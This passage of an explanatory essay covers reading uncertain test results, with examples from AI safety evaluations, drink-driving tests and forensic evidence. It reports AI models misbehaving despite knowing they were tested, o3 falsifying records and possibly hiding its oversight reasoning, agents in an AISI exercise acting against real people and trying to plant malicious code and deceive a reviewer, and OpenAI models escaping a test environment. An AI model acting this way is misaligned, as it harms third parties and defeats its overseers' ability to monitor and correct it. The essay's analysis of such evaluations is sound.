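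A model that is aware it is being tested may still fail. In several of the tests, o3 reasoned at length about who might be checking its work and then misbehaved anyway. The pass rate of a model with a bad tendency could therefore be well below the 90 percent in the example, and it probably varies a lot from test to test.

A drop in visible awareness isn't necessarily good news either. In one test, o3 had a chance to falsify records to avoid a penalty. Between the end of its capabilities training and its release, misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent of samples, and reasoning about oversight or rewards fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell whether the model became more honest or stopped writing that reasoning down.

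Tests that look like real use seem to help. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of OpenAI's simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as for real ones. A pass on those conversations is better evidence of how the model will behave with ordinary users, although we learn little from it about dangerous situations that rarely come up in them.

### Ten runs out of 122

An observed failure rate is as hard to apply to real use as a clean result. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave seven models a hacking challenge on a simulated network, for a total of 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet in 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, the agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and to deceive its human reviewer. The reviewer rejected the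 code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Ten out of 122 is 8 percent, but that is an average over very different models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 |

The zero for the other five models is weak evidence that they are safe. If each had about nine runs and the runs were independent, the upper bound for any one of them is around 28 percent.

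The runs were not all independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind. Several of the ten runs may therefore trace back to one unusual run, which makes the 21 percent less certain than it would be with 43 independent runs.

The rate in AISI's test can't be applied to all uses of Mythos 5 to predict that it will attack someone in 210,000 of every million. AISI gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and most people don't ask a model to break into a network. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended task. But the mistake doesn't explain every case of unsanctioned action, because some agents took such action even with correct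 instructions.

AISI says it can't yet estimate the rate in other settings, which could be far lower. It also can't be sure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, so some of the behaviour may have come from a mistaken belief that everything was part of the exercise. The ten runs do show that current models can behave this way without anyone telling them to, though a single well-documented case would have been enough to show that.

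AISI almost missed the agents' unsanctioned actions. They began on 25 July, but nobody noticed until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test machine. The institute had no system for watching the agents as they worked. It is now reviewing past evaluations for similar behaviour, since some may have looked clean only because nobody was watching for it.

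## How should an uncertain result be reported and acted on?

A doctor may give antibiotics to a patient with a 10 percent chance of meningitis, without claiming that the patient has it, because waiting could be fatal and the antibiotics do little harm. To act sensibly on a test result, people need to know how bad each kind of mistake would be as well as how probable the hidden property is, and the test helps only with the probability.

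### When a small probability is enough

Let p be the probability that the property is present. Suppose that acting needlessly costs C, and that acting when the property is present brings a benefit of B compared with doing nothing. Acting is worthwhile on average if:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

which is the same as:

p > C / (C + B)

The rule is to act when the odds exceed C/B, the ratio of cost to benefit. If the benefit is fifty times the cost, the threshold is a probability of 1/51, or about 2 percent.

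The rule comes from medicine, where Pauker and Kassirer introduced it in the 1970s. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) added a lower threshold for testing and an upper one for treating without a test. Between the two, a test is worth doing because its result could change the decision. The invented six-sign test has likelihood ratios of 9.5 for a positive result and 0.06 for a negative one. If the action threshold is 2 percent and the test itself costs nothing, it is useful when the starting probability is between about 0.2 and 26 percent. Below that range, even a positive result would leave the probability under 2 percent, and above it, even a negative result would leave it over 2 percent.

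Choosing B and C is the hard part. In *The threshold model revisited*, Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018) warn against counting the same risk twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. Suppose a blood thinner prevents 80 percent of clots and causes serious bleeding in 2 percent of patients. If a bleed is as bad as a clot, the drug is worth taking when the risk of a clot without it exceeds 0.02/0.8 = 2.5 percent. For a patient who thinks a bleed is twice as bad as a clot, the threshold is 5 percent.

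If p is the chance that an AI model could help someone make a pathogen, B must likewise allow for the possibility that nobody would try and that the safeguards wouldn't stop everyone who did. If the safeguards would prevent only half the harm, B is halved and a 2 percent threshold rises to almost 4 percent.

### A breath test, an arrest and a conviction

The same evidence can justify one action and not another. The weights in this table are invented:

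| Decision about a driver | Cost of acting needlessly ÷ benefit of acting rightly | Act above |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a breath test | 1/50 | 2% |
| Arrest | 1/2 | 33% |
| Convict | 10 | 91% |

The last row follows William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. With a base rate of 20 percent, a driver who shows exactly four of the six signs has a 50 percent chance of being impaired. That is enough for a breath test and an arrest, but far too little for a conviction. At the checkpoint, a driver who shows the same four signs has a 14 percent chance of being impaired, which is enough only for a breath test.

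Failing a weak test like the walk-and-turn can justify a follow-up such as a breath test, because a breath test takes a few minutes and will clear most sober drivers. The follow-up has to be more accurate than the first test, or at least be wrong for different reasons. If a sober driver failed the walk-and-turn because of a bad knee, repeating it would show very little.

A conviction also needs a probability that doesn't depend on a few cases. In the invented study, 60 impaired drivers and 4 sober ones showed all six signs, so a driver who showed all six had a 94 percent chance of being impaired. If another sample had contained 8 such sober drivers, the chance would have been 88 percent, which is below the threshold. An error of that size would not change the decision to ask for a breath test.

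### Safeguards without proof

AI companies have started to act on dangerous-capability tests before they are sure what the tests show. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy requires these protections for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 could do this, but could not rule it out because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on the relevant tests.

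According to Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections*, a model needs the higher level of protection if it reaches the threshold or if the company has not yet determined that it is sufficiently far below it, so the burden of proof is on the claim of safety. Anthropic also wanted to practise using the protections before it needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

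The protections include classifiers that block a narrow range of information, at first only about biological weapons, and vetted users can get exemptions. These choices keep C low, although the classifiers will still block some legitimate questions by mistake and take extra computing power to run. A narrow safeguard that the company can later remove is worth adopting at a lower probability than a broad or permanent one.

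OpenAI has made similar decisions under its Preparedness Framework, a policy that ties safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model at the Critical level also needs them during development. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry, although the *ChatGPT agent system card* acknowledges that there was no "definitive evidence" that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. In February 2026, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT‑5.3‑Codex system card* describes this as a precaution, taken because OpenAI could not rule out that the model reached the High threshold.

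The next case went further. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems.
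- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets.

OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules, and started monitoring the model's actions during training and testing. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold. On 1 September, the company said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

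The evidence had improved in the meantime. Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed ones. While working on the new version, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system.

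A working attack on an unknown flaw is much stronger evidence than a high benchmark score, because the model has done the dangerous thing itself. But the first condition requires success against "many" systems, and OpenAI published only a few examples, so outsiders have to trust OpenAI for part of the designation. OpenAI still acted in a sensible order. It took precautions when the capability was a serious possibility, ran better tests, and claimed the capability 25 days later.

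To take these precautions, OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and it warns that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work by people who defend computer systems. C should include those delays, which may leave some systems less secure.

### Two ways a precaution can mislead

People can easily mistake a precaution for proof of danger. Nolan (2025) covered the ChatGPT agent decision for *Fortune* under the headline *OpenAI warns that its new ChatGPT Agent has the ability to aid dangerous bioweapon development*. But in the article, an OpenAI researcher says the company can't say for sure that the model could enable a novice to cause severe biological harm.

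Companies add to the confusion. Goldman (2026) reported in *OpenAI's new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that GPT-5.3-Codex "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", while the company wrote in its own blog post that there was no definitive evidence the model could fully automate cyberattacks. A reader could also mistake a new label for a jump in ability, but the blog post *ChatGPT Agent* notes that the agent performed much like earlier models such as o3 on OpenAI's tests.

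The opposite danger is that "cannot rule out" becomes true of every model, because no finite number of tests can reduce a probability to zero. If someone sets B at a million times C, the action threshold is one in a million, and hardly any evidence would be strong enough to clear a model. A statement that a company would make about every model has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives no information about which models are dangerous.

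This may be happening in biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeats the sentence about "definitive evidence" almost word for word, and by February 2026 the company described High treatment in biology as normal for its recent models. That may simply be because they are all near or above the threshold. Elsewhere, the labels still distinguish between models. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card*, GPT-5.2-Codex was very capable in cybersecurity but did not reach High. Anthropic likewise judged that Claude Sonnet 4 did not approach the ASL-3 threshold, although Claude Opus 4 might have crossed it.

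The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for classifying ChatGPT agent as High without waiting for definitive evidence. The praise seems deserved, but a company that has taken the precaution may feel less need to find out whether the model has the capability. It would help if the company announced in advance what result would rule the capability out and when it will review its decision. A rough probability would also help, since "cannot rule out" could mean 3 percent or 70 percent.

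Critics have also accused OpenAI of being too slow to take precautions. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity should also have triggered safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging work. OpenAI replied that these safeguards are necessary only if a model can also work independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated this ability. The company admitted that its policy's wording was ambiguous but said it was confident it had complied with the law.

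Whatever the policy requires, OpenAI applied two standards of proof to the same model. It put safeguards in place for hacking because the model might have the capability, but did without them for independent work because the model hadn't demonstrated that ability, even though OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure it.

A similar argument followed in July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. In *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has ...* (Nolan, 2026), several safety experts said the models appeared to have already reached the Critical level. OpenAI has since said that it assessed one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. The founder of the Midas Project thought the models had reached Critical, but conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" left room for dispute. If experts can't tell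 whether a real attack meets the definition, more test results may not settle the question.

### Four ways to report one result

Suppose an officer has to report the result for the driver who showed exactly four signs, a score four times as common among impaired drivers as among sober ones.

| Form | Example | What the reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Bare score | "She showed four of six signs." | How common that is in each group, and the base rate |
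| Likelihood ratio | "Impaired drivers are four times as likely as sober ones to show exactly four signs." | The base rate |
| Range of probabilities | "Her chance of impairment is 14 percent if 4 percent of such drivers are impaired, and 50 percent if 20 percent are." | Which base rate fits her case |
| Verbal scale | "The result moderately supports impairment." | What "moderately" means, and the base rate |

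The bare score is the safest claim, but few readers can use it. The likelihood ratio conveys the strength of the evidence, though many people will misread a ratio of four as "she is four times as likely to be impaired as sober", which would be an 80 percent chance of impairment. The range of probabilities prevents that mistake by showing how much the answer depends on the base rate. It is probably the best form for most readers, especially when expressed in natural frequencies.

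Words for the strength of evidence mean different things to different people, though they are easy to remember. Deeks and Altman call a likelihood ratio above 10 strong evidence, while "strong" support in the Digital Consciousness Model began as a ratio of 8. A DNA analyst, who may report ratios in the millions, would hardly call either strong. The phrase "consistent with", which New Jersey allows its drug recognition experts to use, doesn't indicate how strong the evidence is.

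Labels can also hide mixed results. In *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, Samadi (2026) examines how OpenAI rated GPT-4o's ability to persuade people. OpenAI's overall label was "Medium", but the model's voice was in the low range and its text only "marginally" crossed into medium. Samadi points out that people may repeat the label more readily than the qualification.

### Should an expert give the court one number?

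Forensic scientists have argued for years about likelihood ratios, which the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes recommended in a 2015 guideline for expert reports. The case for them is that they let an expert judge only her own evidence and leave the rest to the court. An expert on glass can judge how much more probable a match is if the suspect broke the window than if he didn't, but she usually knows nothing about his alibi. The court knows the rest of the evidence, so it can set the starting odds and use her ratio to update them.

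Lund and Iyer (2017), in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence*, object that the theory behind Bayes' rule doesn't justify a juror multiplying his starting odds by somebody else's likelihood ratio, which may depend on assumptions he would reject. The theory describes how one person should combine her own odds with her own ratio. They propose a "lattice of assumptions", which means calculating the ratio under many reasonable sets of assumptions and showing how much it changes. They illustrate this with the refractive index of glass and with scores from automated fingerprint comparison.

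In the 1986 study of drug recognition experts, the likelihood ratio of a positive opinion could be anywhere from 0.9 to 2.4, depending on how many of the 18 untested suspects were free of drugs. An expert who told a court only that the ratio was 2.4 would be presenting the most favourable assumption as a finding.

Gittelson, Berger and colleagues (2018), who support the use of likelihood ratios, replied in *A response to "Likelihood ratio as weight of evidence"* that everyone agrees jurors should not accept one blindly, and that courts often examine the basis for an expert's figure. They argued that Lund and Iyer were attacking a practice that does not exist. They consider it best practice to present the ratio with its basis, and they don't think experts should limit themselves to cases with adequate data.

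Another reply, also titled *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2018), relies on the statistician I. J. Good's argument that, under reasonable assumptions, the likelihood ratio is the right measure of evidence. This is a good reason to prefer the ratio to other measures, but it doesn't settle whose probabilities should be used to calculate it.

Researchers disagree about whether to put a range around the ratio. Taroni, Bozza and colleagues (2016), in *Rejoinder*, argue that a probability already expresses the expert's uncertainty, so it makes no sense to be uncertain about the probability itself. This is largely right for one person making her own decision, because she has to settle on some number. But suppose two experts each report a ratio of 10, one from a study of 10,000 people and the other from a guess based on a few cases. A juror has much more reason to revise the second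 figure if he learns something new, and he can't know that from the ratio alone.

Both sides want courts to know where a ratio comes from, so they disagree less in practice than their argument suggests. The objection to a single figure is strongest when different reasonable assumptions would lead to different decisions. An expert should then give the range and explain which assumptions produce it. NIST, the American standards institute where Lund and Iyer work, reported their concern that courts might treat the question as settled while other methods are still being developed.

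### Rewriting an overstated claim

Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) suggests asking what exactly someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match. The questions were written for AI benchmarks, but they work equally well on this sentence about a driver:

> She failed a roadside test that is 91 percent accurate, so there is a 91 percent chance that she was impaired.

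The San Diego study measured alcohol, not impairment, and its 91 percent was the share of officers' estimates that were correct, not the chance that a driver who failed was over the limit. If the officer in this case made the same kind of estimate, the data support something more like this:

> After three roadside tests, the officer estimated that the driver was over the legal alcohol limit. In a study of 297 drivers in San Diego, officers made that estimate for 98 percent of drivers over the limit and 29 percent of those under it. If the same error rates apply here, her chance of being over the limit depends on how many drivers stopped in similar circumstances are over it. If 30 percent are, her chance is roughly 50 to 70 percent. If 72 percent are, as in San Diego, it is roughly 85 to 95 percent. The study did not measure driving ability.
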